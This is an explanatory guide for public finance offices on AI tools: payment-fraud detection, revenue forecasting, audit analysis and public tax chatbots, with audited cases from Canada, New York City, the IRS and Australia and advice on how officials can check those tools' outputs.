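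Finding duplicate payments involves comparing pairs of invoices, and a city with 50,000 invoices a year has about 1.25 billion pairs. A tool that wrongly matched one pair in a million would list about 1,250 false duplicates. Many tools therefore compare invoices only within groups, such as those for the same amount, and miss duplicates that fall in different groups. The finance officer has to judge whether two matching payments were for the same thing, since twelve monthly rent payments to one landlord agree on nearly every field even though the city owes all of them.

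Matching also works across different sets of records, but these matches can be even easier to misread. GAO compared recipients of a US tax credit for health insurance with federal death records. Thomas told Congress that the preliminary results included over 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4% of everyone who received the credit for 2023. In 7,000 of these cases, the reported date of death was before enrolment, which suggests either fraud or a wrong death record. The other 51,000 or so apparently enrolled while alive, but payments may have continued too long after they died.

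The UK's Department for Transport pays grants towards electric vehicle charging points. A fraudulent claimant could support several claims with the same photograph, or with different photographs of one charger. According to the National Audit Office, the department's counter-fraud team and data scientists built a tool that finds similar images using deep learning, a form of machine learning. An investigator still has to decide whether two pictures show the same charger or two chargers of the same model on similar brick walls. By July 2025 the department had completed a pilot, recovered small amounts of money and blocked further dealings with fraudulent vendors. It had also started to use the tool in other grant schemes.

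### Rules and outliers

A rule flags every payment that meets a condition set in advance. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has dashboards that combine its spending data and highlight anomalies, such as a fuel card used twice in one day. The finance team supplies the context (the driver may have filled a van and then a generator), and the counter-fraud team investigates possible fraud, prioritising larger payments. Suppliers provide some of the data and update it at different intervals, so reviewers also need to know how old each figure is.

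Rules are easy to explain to a supplier or an auditor, but they work only if the office holds the right data. The Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open procurement data, lists 73 warning signs of fraud and corruption, such as payments that exceed the value of the contract. The National Audit Office found that the UK could not use these signs until recently because of how it organised its procurement data. The Partnership believes a new central platform will make 43 of the 73 usable.

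Outlier detection software learns what is usual for a supplier, department or account and ranks payments by how far they depart from it, so nobody has to specify the problem in advance. Suppose a city requires a second approval for purchases of $10,000 or more. One supplier's invoices to the roads department are usually about $2,000 and typically differ from that by $400. In the last week of the financial year, the supplier sends four invoices of $9,600 each. A simple outlier score divides an invoice's distance from the usual amount by the typical distance. Each of these invoices scores 19 ($7,600 divided by $400), which puts all four at the top of the list.

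The department may have bought its winter road salt early to avoid a price rise, under a contract the council had already approved, with a separate order for each of its four depots. Or a manager may have wanted $38,400 of work done and asked the supplier to split the bill so that nobody else would have to approve it. The supplier, dates and amounts are identical in both cases, so the officer can't tell them apart using a score calculated from that data. The officer needs to see the contract, orders and delivery records, and find out who asked for four invoices. Splitting the bill to avoid approval breaks the rule, but it isn't necessarily fraud, because the manager may have got fair value for the money and only wanted to avoid a slow approval.

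A tool could also miss the split in this example. In a department where $9,600 is an ordinary invoice, none of the four would stand out, and the software would have to add up each supplier's invoices over a week or a month to detect the split. Repeated misconduct is even harder to detect, because if managers split purchases every month, split purchases are normal in the data and their outlier scores will be low.

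More complex tools analyse many fields together. An isolation forest, for example, repeatedly splits the records at random points and gives the highest scores to records that are isolated after few splits. This can be useful for journal entries, the bookkeeping lines that staff use to correct amounts or move them between accounts. A journal entry may have no supplier or invoice to check, so the tool uses the pair of accounts, the amount, the time, the person who made the entry and whether that person typed it by hand. Accountants make many legitimate but unusual entries at year-end, when someone hiding an overspend would also be making entries. The officer has to ask for the reason and the supporting document, and the score gives little indication of which field made the entry unusual.

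The NHS Counter Fraud Authority, which tackles fraud in England's health service, began a machine learning pilot called Project Athena in early 2024. It looks for anomalies that could indicate fraud, such as invoices for goods nobody supplied or staff working elsewhere while claiming to be sick. Health experts add context to reduce false positives. For example, a nurse's second job might look suspicious in payroll data but have ended before the sick leave began.

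### Links between suppliers and staff

Network analysis takes lists of companies, directors, addresses, bank accounts and employees and links entries that have something in common. The resulting map or ranking of connections can reveal that two firms bidding against each other have the same director, or that a new supplier's bank account belongs to the employee who approves its invoices. The second case would defeat segregation of duties even though two names appear on the paperwork.

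Many links have an innocent explanation. Hundreds of small companies may register at their accountant's address, and an employee's sister may run a legitimate catering firm. The finance officer has to find out whether the employee declared the connection and had any influence over the purchase. The records may also be wrong. The UK's company register has traditionally not verified the information companies file, and a parliamentary committee concluded that errors and fake entries undermined it. In 2024, the registrar gained powers to check and remove information.

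The National Audit Office describes two such tools. The Department for Education has one that links the directors and companies receiving its money, and is adding a risk ranking for training providers. The Public Sector Fraud Authority, which supports counter-fraud work across the UK government, is rolling out the Single Network Analytics Platform. The platform gives users risk scores for UK-registered companies and information on their links. It grew out of analysts' work to find companies that were dissolving themselves to avoid repaying Bounce Back Loans, which were offered to small firms during the pandemic.

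### Expected and realised savings

The table gives the savings that public bodies stated for these tools, as of July 2025.

| Tool | Status | Stated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Transport image matching | Completed pilot | Under £100,000 |
| Network Rail dashboards | In regular use | £100,000 to £1 million |
| Department for Education director links | Proof of concept | £100,000 to £1 million |
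| Project Athena | Pilot | £10 million to £100 million, expected |
| Single Network Analytics Platform and earlier loan work | In regular use for loan recovery, otherwise rolling out | Over £100 million |

Project Athena's figure is the only one labelled as expected, and its range is wide because the tool is still being piloted. Adding it to the others would be a mistake. The Counter Fraud Authority reported that it was already getting back £3 for every £1 spent, but it credited Athena with only part of that return. Network Rail's ratio is much higher, at 15 to 1, and covers all its counter-fraud data analytics. A high ratio can still mean a small saving, since saving £150,000 by spending £10,000 would also be 15 to 1.

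Realised savings also take different forms. The Department for Transport got money back. The Public Sector Fraud Authority reported £268 million saved by March 2023 through the loan analytics, partly by identifying companies that were dissolving fraudulently. Stopping a dissolution preserves the debt, but the government presumably still has to collect it, so a finance director should ask how much of such a figure has been received in cash.

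### Sorting spending into categories

Automatic classification raises the same problem as assigning an account code to an invoice, but across the whole ledger. The software uses the supplier's name, the description and the codes that staff chose in the past to assign each payment to a category, such as vehicles, legal advice or building repairs. Finance offices use the category totals to compare departments, negotiate with large suppliers and build forecasts.

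The closest case in the National Audit Office's collection classifies misconduct rather than spending. A model for HM Prison and Probation Service, trained on thousands of staff misconduct records, labels free-text summaries by type of fraud, corruption or bribery. Staff used to do this by hand, and the service now describes the work as semi-automated, with savings of £10,000 to £100,000.

The share of payments that the software classifies correctly can be a misleading guide to whether the spending totals are reliable. If it classifies 950 of 1,000 payments correctly, but the other 50 include the largest construction contract, the totals may be useless. An officer should therefore check the largest payments individually and sample the rest. The software also reproduces errors in the records it is trained on. If clerks have coded benches as building repairs for years, it will learn to do the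 same and will appear accurate when tested against the clerks' codes.

Some classification choices require an accountant's judgement rather than greater accuracy. For example, whether a new roof counts as maintenance or investment may determine which funds the council can legally use. The office also needs to record the date of any change in categories. Otherwise, a fall in "repairs" could just mean that the software now puts roofs in another category.

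### Forecasting revenue, cash and expenditure

A forecasting tool estimates future amounts from past ones, sometimes with outside data such as wages or house prices. A council uses revenue forecasts to decide how much it can spend. A treasurer uses cash forecasts to make sure there is enough in the bank on payday, so a forecast that puts a tax receipt two weeks too early is wrong even if the annual total is right. Expenditure forecasts are harder to interpret because departments respond to them. For example, a department that expects to lose its unspent money in June may well spend it in May.

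Traditional forecasting methods include ARIMA, which predicts a series from its past values and past forecast errors, and regression, which estimates how revenue moves with other variables. Machine learning can find more complicated patterns, but it usually needs a lot of data, and ten years of quarterly tax receipts are only 40 numbers.

The results of public tests are mixed. In *Applying machine learning in tax revenue forecasting*, Wong and La (2024), who both worked for the treasury of the Australian state of Victoria, compared nine methods on two of the state's taxes, using several forecast horizons, sample periods and ways of measuring errors. Machine learning did not improve the forecasts of payroll tax. For land transfer duty, which people pay when they buy property, it did better than the benchmark models, but by their own summary only "marginally". A treasury could reasonably decide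 that such a small gain doesn't justify a model that is harder to explain to ministers.

Analysts forecasting revenue may do better to focus on preparing the data than on choosing a model. In 2024 research on sales tax, Larson and Overton compared traditional methods with two machine learning methods and found that data preparation affected accuracy more than the model did, according to Miami University's *The Crucial Role of Preprocessing in Revenue Forecasting*. For a city, preparation would include removing a one-off back payment or adjusting for a change in the tax rate.

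A method without machine learning achieved a larger gain over official forecasts. *Forecasting pandemic tax revenues in a small, open economy* (2021) tested a regression on Bulgarian taxes. For personal income tax, the regression's mean absolute error (its average miss) was 71.7, compared with 287.7 for the finance ministry's official forecasts and 320.0 for an ARIMA model, all in the same currency units. The ARIMA model's mean error was also 320.0 in size, which can happen only if every miss is in the same direction. An office should track the mean absolute error to see how large its errors are, and the mean error to see whether they lean one way.

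### Recording and scoring staff adjustments

Staff often have information that no model has, such as when a large shop will close, and they should be able to change a forecast. But their judgement doesn't always improve on a model's forecast. *Judgmental vs. time series vs. deterministic models in local revenue forecasting* reports that in the town of Davie, Florida, simple time-series models beat the budget officers' forecasts of franchise and utility receipts.

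To learn whether adjustments help, the office has to save the model's forecast before anyone changes it. It then records the size of each change, the reason, the evidence, the date and the person who made it. When the actual figure arrives, the office compares both the original and adjusted forecasts with it. In this invented example, the amounts are millions of dollars of sales tax.

| Quarter | Model | Adjustment and reason | Final | Actual | Model's miss | Final miss |
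|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | +0.5, new shopping centre | 10.5 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10.4 | −0.3, general caution | 10.1 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10.2 | −0.3, general caution | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 11.0 | −0.8, large shop closing | 10.2 | 10.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The adjustments reduced the average miss from $375,000 to $200,000. All of the improvement came from the two changes based on specific information, while the two made out of caution increased the error. The final forecast was too low in every quarter, by $200,000 on average, whereas the model's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. Four quarters are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but after a few years a record like this should show which kinds of reasons for adjusting a forecast tend to make it more accurate.

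A treasurer may have good reason to be cautious, because a shortfall usually causes more trouble than a surplus. An explicit reserve that the council can see and vote on would be better than caution hidden in the forecast, which outsiders rarely see. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, Diego Pedregal notes that official forecasters often know about problems in their forecasts long before the public does, and that some of this information never leaves their institutions.

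### Reading the audit reports of 50 states

Language models can also analyse documents about spending. Every US state, local government, nonprofit or university that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year must have a "single audit", which covers its financial statements and its compliance with programme rules. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must follow up the findings that affect its programmes, and agencies have six months to issue a decision on each audit report.

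In May 2026, HHS launched the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO), which uses AI to analyse at least five years of single audits from all 50 states. It looks for recipients that leave serious problems unresolved or don't file their audits. Gustav Chiarello, the assistant secretary in charge, told the Associated Press that the tools include ChatGPT and that nobody had acted on the audits before. The department said its first analysis found control problems that had lasted five years or more, and hundreds of grantees with missing audits. The department can withhold payments, refuse to cover costs or end a grant.

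Other evidence supports the claim that audit findings go unresolved. GAO counted 162 findings in 37 states for the cash welfare programme Temporary Assistance for Needy Families alone. Of these, 56 were in the most severe category, and 37 had recurred for two or more years.

HHS has not claimed any realised savings and called it "too early to estimate the full financial savings". Chiarello told the Wall Street Journal that the department's wasteful or fraudulent spending was $100 billion to $200 billion a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS launches AI-powered audit crackdown on states, grantees*. This is his estimate of the whole problem, not of what AERO has found or will save.

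HHS has described few safeguards. When the Associated Press asked how the department would guard against AI mistakes, Chiarello answered that officials were evaluating public reports rather than uncovering new information. This gives a grantee some protection, since it can point to the page that the software misread, but a model could still treat a resolved finding as open, or count one finding twice because the auditor renumbered it. HHS's announcement doesn't mention an error rate or a requirement that an official read the original finding before the department acts on it.

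HHS disclosed slightly more about an earlier tool at one of its agencies. *AI Audit Resolution Assistant*, an entry in HHS's list of AI uses, describes software that retrieves passages from single audits, summarises the findings and helps produce decision letters. The agency evaluated the model's accuracy on public audit data, but the entry gives no results. The agency planned to measure success by the increase in audits assigned to each auditor, which would improve even if auditors checked less carefully.

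Lawyers at Polsinelli, a firm that advises hospitals, object in National Law Review's *HHS's AERO Initiative* (2026) that HHS has published no method that grantees could challenge. They also found no public evidence of bias testing or human oversight, which they say the department's own standards require. They warn that a finding against a state agency could affect hospitals that had no part in it. The firm is offering to represent those hospitals and relies partly on a White House memo that the administration had already replaced, but its complaint about the lack of a published method still seems right.

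Other critics worry about how the administration will use the results, arguing that its anti-fraud campaign has mostly targeted states led by Democrats. The administration has withheld hundreds of millions of dollars in Medicaid money from Minnesota and more than $1 billion from California, Healthcare Dive reported. It has also admitted a major mistake in data it used to help justify a Medicaid fraud investigation in New York, though the Associated Press did not attribute the mistake to AI. Analysing every state's audits could make detection more even-handed, but officials still choose which states to penalise.

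Finding problems faster also doesn't guarantee that anyone deals with them. Bureaucracy Times' *CMS Found Possible Errors in Medicaid Financial Data* (2026) describes an inspector general's report on the HHS agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The agency's accuracy checks flagged 57 financial reports for 2019, from 16 states, as potentially wrong. The agency had no written procedure for following up, so it did nothing about them, and the staff who review the rates paid to Medicaid insurers never received the results.

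## Chatbots for taxpayers, suppliers and finance staff

A public chatbot answers taxpayers and suppliers directly, and they may act on the answer within minutes. Officials don't see the answer first, so they can't check it as a clerk can check a captured invoice or a flagged payment. Finance staff who use a chatbot can check its answer before it affects a budget or a purchase.

### Scripted bots, retrieval bots and general assistants

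With a scripted bot, the user picks from menus or types a keyword, and the software returns text that an official wrote in advance. The bot can't invent a tax rule, but it can fail to recognise a question or return outdated text. An office can in principle test every path through the script.

A retrieval bot searches a set of official documents for passages related to a user's question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The number of possible questions and answers is practically unlimited, so nobody can test them all.

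General assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answer mainly from what the model learned in training, but sometimes also use a web search or the user's own files. Finance staff use them to draft, summarise and look things up. If an office connects one to its purchasing manual, it becomes a retrieval bot for purchasing questions.

### A retrieval answer, step by step

Suppose that since January a city has charged a penalty of 5% of unpaid business tax for each month or part of a month that the tax is late. A café owner who owes $4,000 is six weeks late. That counts as two months, so her penalty is 10%, or $400. She asks the city's chatbot, "I'm six weeks late with my tax, what's the penalty?"

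Her question is incomplete, because the city may also collect property tax and she may have an extension that moves her due date. A clerk would probably ask about both, but a bot may assume the most common case.

The software then converts her question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the lists for thousands of short passages cut from the city's web pages, and selects the closest few. A passage about late property tax uses nearly the same words, so the search may return that instead. Last year's page on business tax is an even closer match. If that page is still online and gives the old flat penalty of 5%, the bot will quote it correctly and report an outdated figure of $200. Better models don't reliably fix this, so somebody has to remove the old page from the search on the day the rule changes.

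Splitting pages into passages can also separate a rule from its exceptions. For example, one passage might give the penalty while the next exempts businesses in their first year. If the search returns only the first passage, a new business will get the wrong answer.

Next, the model receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer only from them. It may still add something from its training. It may also misapply the right passage. If the model treats six weeks as one and a half months, it will calculate a penalty of 7.5%, or $300, while quoting the correct rule.

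The bot cites its source with a link, which shows where a passage came from but not whether the answer follows from it. In the $300 case, the link leads to the correct page, but the café owner would have to redo the calculation to find the missing $100.

The chatbot should hand some questions over to a person, such as a taxpayer's dispute about whether she owes the tax at all. But it may not recognise such a question. Or it may send her to a queue that has closed for the day, or to a clerk who can't see the chat or her account.

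### Checking answers that nobody reviews

If an official had to approve every answer, the chatbot would be as slow as email. The office therefore has to rely on testing before launch, limits on what the chatbot may answer, a working hand-over to staff, and regular reviews of past conversations.

To test a chatbot, tax officers can write questions with known answers, including some on recently changed rules and some that the bot should refuse. They should count correct, incomplete, wrong and refused answers separately, because a bot could avoid wrong answers by refusing every question. They should also save the passages that the search returned so they can tell whether an error came from a failed search or a misapplied rule, since the two need different fixes.

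Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers need to repeat questions and vary the wording. If a bot gets a particular question right 90% of the time, a tester who asks it once has a 10% chance of seeing a wrong answer. Asking five times raises the chance of seeing at least one to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming the attempts are independent.

Limiting what the bot can do prevents some errors. The city could let it explain the penalty rule but send the café owner to an ordinary calculator for the amount. The bot could tell suppliers who have signed in the status of a payment, but it should never accept new bank details, because that would create another way to commit the invoice fraud described earlier. Strict limits also make the bot less useful, and users who get too many refusals will phone anyway.

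Reading chatbot logs works best with a random sample, because complaints come only from people who noticed a mistake, and users have little reason to suspect a wrong answer that reads well. If users don't sign in, the office probably can't contact those it misled, so reading logs mostly protects later users.

### Canada's chatbot and its human agents

Few audits have tested both a chatbot and the staff whose workload it is meant to reduce. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) did so for Charlie, a bot on the tax agency's website that answered general questions about taxes and benefits. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based, so it belongs with the scripted bots.

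The auditors asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. It answered two of the six accurately, while other public AI tools, not named in the audit, answered five accurately. The auditors also found that Charlie's answers tended to be brief, with little context.

To test human agents, they made 167 calls between February and May 2025, asking general questions and scoring accuracy and completeness separately. They also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each area, which included questions about callers' own accounts. The table shows how often the agents were accurate.

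| Area | Auditors' calls, general questions | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Charlie's score of one in three covers all three areas, and the agents' simple average over the same areas was 42%. Press reports instead compared Charlie's score with the agents' 17%, which covers only individual taxes, and this makes the bot look better than the staff. It is also unclear whether Charlie was asked the same questions as the agents.

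The bigger problem is that six questions are far too few. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, two correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The agency spent $18 million on Charlie, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), a National Post article reposted by Unpublished. Its headline calls the bot "wrong most of the time". The test can't establish that, but the result is a good reason to run a proper one.

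Some of the figures for human agents are also uncertain. Only about a fifth of the calls agents answer involve general questions, so the middle column may be based on around ten calls per area. The large gap between the first two columns suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which questions callers ask. An office that tests its bot on easy questions and its staff on hard ones would not get a fair comparison.

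The audit's findings on quality review may be more useful for chatbot oversight than Charlie's score. Since 2019 the agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% for its agents, based on reviews by staff who listened to recorded calls. It reviewed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25. When the auditors rechecked 51 of these reviews, they agreed with most of the accuracy ratings but found many more incomplete answers than the reviewers had. For business taxes, the reviewers had rated every call accurate and complete, while the auditors found only half complete. One reviewer had passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

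The agency also did little with the results. It spent over 130,000 hours on reviews and only 2,200 hours on the resulting coaching, feedback or training. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, compared with 45% for call length and keeping to schedule. When reviewers found a wrong answer, nobody corrected it with the caller. The same could easily happen with chatbot logs if an office counts how many conversations it has read but doesn't track whether it fixed the wrong answers.

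In 2026, the agency told reporters that its agents' accuracy had passed 90%, the Saskatoon radio station CKOM reported. This figure is again the agency's own, so it needs an outside check like the one in 2025.

Charlie's score is also a poor guide to the agency's newer generative chatbot. In October 2025, the agency promised a parliamentary committee that it would expand that bot's material from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). More pages let the bot answer more questions, but they also add similar and outdated passages that its search can confuse with the right ones. The bot handled over 445,000 sessions and 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA*, 2026). Those numbers measure use, not accuracy.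 If 5% of the answers were wrong, for instance, taxpayers would have received about 33,000 wrong answers in one tax season.

### New York City's MyCity bot

New York launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions from business owners. It seems to have been a retrieval bot, since the city counted any answer that drew on content outside two sets of its web pages as a hallucination.

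By early 2024 journalists had caught New York City's chatbot giving illegal advice. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported that it misstated local policies and that the city was leaving it online. In two of the best-known examples, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash. The journalists' tests did not measure an error rate, but a few such examples are enough to show that the chatbot was unsafe for legal questions.

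The city responded with repairs and a stronger warning. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city now called the bot "a beta product" on its page and told users to check every answer against the links and not to treat answers as legal advice. The warning leaves a shop owner who used the bot because she didn't know the rule to check the answer herself. In March 2025, the city extended the bot to general government services.

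An audit at the end of that year found that the bot was still unreliable. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The bot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It also failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered once the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Users who write English less fluently may therefore get worse service. The comptroller reports examples like these but no overall score, and cautions that the results can't be generalized to all questions.

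The city's technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but it calculated this from only the questions its system recorded, which were fewer than users asked. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 920, and reviewers rate 880 answers accurate. Accuracy is then 95.7% for recorded questions but 88% for all questions. Using all questions, the comptroller recalculated the rate for August 2025 as 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement". Its weekly reports for August recorded no inconsistent answers, which is hard to believe given how easily the auditors found some.

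User ratings are inconclusive. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The comptroller emphasised that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office emphasised that about 2% of all answers drew a negative rating. The office's figure assumes that users who left no rating were satisfied, which is clearly wrong. But people who rate answers are probably unhappier than average, so 71% isn't a good estimate for all users either. The city would have learned far more by having a tax or licensing officer read 200 randomly chosen conversations.

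The office disagreed with the comptroller's recommendation to probe the bot systematically for flaws, saying it already did so. It supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence. It also had no plans to take the bot out of beta.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end the bot to save money. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), he put its cost at around half a million dollars, and the city had not yet set a date for taking it down. By then the bot had been public for more than two years, almost two of them after the first reports of illegal advice.

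### The US tax agency's bots

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a scripted bot for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration tested it in March 2025 and reported the results in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). Auditors followed 206 routes through the menus and found that 29 (14%) needed improvement, for example because they had broken links or linked to a form without instructions for completing it. They also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 (83%), the bot didn't recognise the term or gave an insufficient answer. Typing "Debit Card" returned the user to the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code.

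These percentages reflect technical failures and thin answers more than wrong tax advice, and the 53 terms are not a sample of what taxpayers type. Still, the test is more thorough than Canada's six questions, and most of the problems it found should have been easy to catch before launch. The Spanish version had no search box. The IRS says it has since fixed the links and answers and asked the vendor to add Spanish search.

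At the end of a session, the bot asked users whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service". IRS officials told the auditors that they did not collect or review the responses. The agency had credited its chat tools with reducing demand on its phone lines, although it had no performance measures for them.

The hand-over to human staff often failed too. TIGTA classed 54% of about 636,000 live chats from February 2023 to December 2024 as unresolved. In 40% of these, the taxpayer left before reaching anyone. In another 24%, the employee told the taxpayer to phone, which the chat was supposed to make unnecessary. One cause may be that taxpayers who chose the wrong menu options in the bot couldn't verify their identity later, so employees couldn't discuss their accounts. The IRS began testing a fix in March 2025. The 54% is approximate because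 employees sometimes recorded no outcome for a chat, or more than one. The same system also reported one employee handling 603 chats at once, when the limit was three.

In a separate review of 200 recorded IRS calls, the inspector general found that 52 callers (26%) did not get quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. The two reviews measured different things, so they can't show whether the bot or the phone line is better.

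TIGTA did not test the voice bots that answer some IRS phone lines. The IRS's advisory council tried both the voice bots and the chatbots and recommended continuing the experiment with several changes, according to FedScoop's *IRS’s AI voicebots and chatbots have room to grow, advisory panel says*. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, was less positive. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that her annual report to Congress described widespread complaints about unhelpful AI tools, though an error rate can't be calculated from complaints.

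### Staff use and invented citations

When an employee asks the question, there is at least someone who can check the answer before it takes effect. The Canadian tax agency wants to use AI and automation to help its call-centre agents give more accurate answers, Global News (2025) reported. An experienced agent might notice that the bot has quoted last year's penalty. A new agent with a caller waiting probably won't, and the caller will then hear the mistake from a human voice, which may make it more convincing. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse.)

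Using a chatbot to draft a budget note is fairly safe if the analyst supplies the figures and checks the draft against them. The chatbot may still describe a $2 million overspend as an underspend, or add a plausible reason for the overspend that nobody in the department gave. Explanations need as much checking as numbers, because the council may rely on an explanation when deciding to cut a programme.

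Using an assistant to look up a purchasing rule is riskier. If a buyer asks a general assistant whether a $45,000 contract needs competitive bids, it may give another state's limit or one that the council has since lowered. A buyer who relies on that answer may lead the city to sign an unlawful contract, even if the price is fair. The buyer should read the current rule, so the assistant mostly saves time in finding it.

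In the best-known failure of this kind, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report in 2025 that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers on benefits. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, and a corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

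The recommendations may well be sound, but readers can't check them without repeating the research if the cited sources don't exist. The department also accepted the work without checking its citations, like the storekeeper who signs for 40 benches without counting them. One employee could have searched for every cited work in perhaps a day or two, at a tiny cost compared with the fee.

Anyone checking a citation needs to confirm that the source exists, that it supports the claim and, for a law or policy, that it is still in force. An assistant that provides real links makes the first check easy but helps much less with the other two. Governments can ask for all three checks in their contracts, require consultants to disclose AI use, and hold back the last payment until somebody has checked a sample.

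### Who pays for a wrong answer

If the café owner pays a $300 penalty because the chatbot told her to, she still owes the city $100. The person who relied on the wrong answer usually bears the loss. Canadians who file incorrectly after bad advice from a tax agency call centre have no legal recourse, according to David Rotfleisch, a tax lawyer interviewed for a report carried by the radio station CJME. The agency may choose to waive penalties and interest caused by its own mistakes, but the tax is still due.

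US law can be just as strict when someone asks for money that a statute doesn't allow. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and a government employee gave him an outdated form. He earned more than the current rule allowed and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Treasury can't pay money that Congress hasn't authorised, even to a person whom an official misled. A chatbot that retrieves an outdated page can give the same kind of wrong advice to thousands of people.

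The IRS must, however, cancel a penalty caused by an employee's wrong written advice in reply to a specific written question, if the taxpayer gave accurate information. It is unclear whether this rule protects someone who relied on a chatbot, since no employee wrote the reply.

Private companies may have less protection than governments when their chatbots give wrong advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. New York's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, alluded to that case when discussing the city's MyCity chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). He was worried about losing the public's trust. A business owner who follows a city chatbot's wrong tax advice may also lose money,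 and may find it harder to recover than the airline passenger did.

A finance office can reduce this unfairness without changing the tax owed. It can give every user a dated transcript with a reference number, and promise to waive any penalty it legally can when the transcript shows that the bot was wrong. The café owner would still have to pay the missing $100, but she wouldn't owe a penalty for relying on the city's website.

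## Scoring payments and claims for fraud

Unlike using a chatbot, being scored for fraud is not a choice. The software scores every payment or claim in the queue, most of which are honest, and a high score can delay or stop payment. While the outlier tools described earlier look for unusual payments, a fraud classifier learns from past cases that officials have marked as fraudulent or legitimate.

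### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a city gives grants to small businesses and wants a fraud score for each new application. It starts with 20,000 past applications. For each one, it lists what officials knew at the time, such as the age of the business, the amount requested and whether the same bank account appeared on another application. It also adds a label showing whether officials refused the application as fraudulent. A training program then adjusts the weight on each fact until the scores separate the applications labeled fraudulent from the rest as well as possible. A shared bank account might raise the score a lot, while ten years of trading might lower it slightly. Engineers call this supervised learning because the program learns from examples that already have labels. Here the labels record officials' decisions, which may be wrong.

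The city should hold back a few thousand applications and test the finished model on them, because a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them. The most recent applications are the best to hold back, since the model will have to work on future cases.

When a new application arrives, the model might give it a fraud probability of 0.31. If the scores are calibrated, about 31 of every 100 applications with that score would get the fraud label. The city sets a threshold, perhaps 0.25, and the software refers anything above it to an official. The official reads the documents, possibly calls the applicant, and approves or refuses the grant. That decision becomes a label for the next version of the model.

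Models also get worse with time. If fraudsters work out that shared bank accounts get them caught, they will open separate ones, and looking for shared accounts will no longer help the model detect them. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of a classifier that screens some British benefit payments, gives two triggers for retraining: a significant drop in performance and a fairness assessment that finds disparities between groups.

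### Selection bias in the labels

The city knows only which past grants its officials investigated and what they concluded, not which grants were actually fraudulent. A model trained on this data can be badly wrong.

Suppose the city has paid 1,000 grants to restaurants and 1,000 to builders, and 2% of each are fraudulent. Investigators distrusted restaurants, so they examined 500 restaurant grants and only 50 builders' grants. They found 10 frauds among the restaurants and 1 among the builders. If the training data treats every unexamined grant as honest, restaurants look ten times as risky as builders (1% against 0.1%). The model will refer more restaurants, investigators will find more fraud there, and the next version will be trained on records that overstate the difference even more.

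Training only on the investigated grants would fix the problem in this example, because the fraud rate among them is 2% in both trades. But this works only if the investigators picked grants at random within each trade. Real investigators pick cases that look suspicious, so the grants they examined don't represent the others. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported that British MPs had a similar concern about the benefits model, warning that a model trained on historical data could take on human biases.

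The usual remedy is to review some randomly chosen cases, including ones with low scores, and to train the model on those too. This takes staff time for cases that are nearly all honest, but without it an office can't find out what fraud its model misses. Random checks don't correct wrong labels, though. If officials refused an honest application as fraudulent because the owner couldn't produce a document in time, the model will treat it as an example of fraud.

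### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of all fraudulent cases that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent. High recall with low precision is common when fraud is rare.

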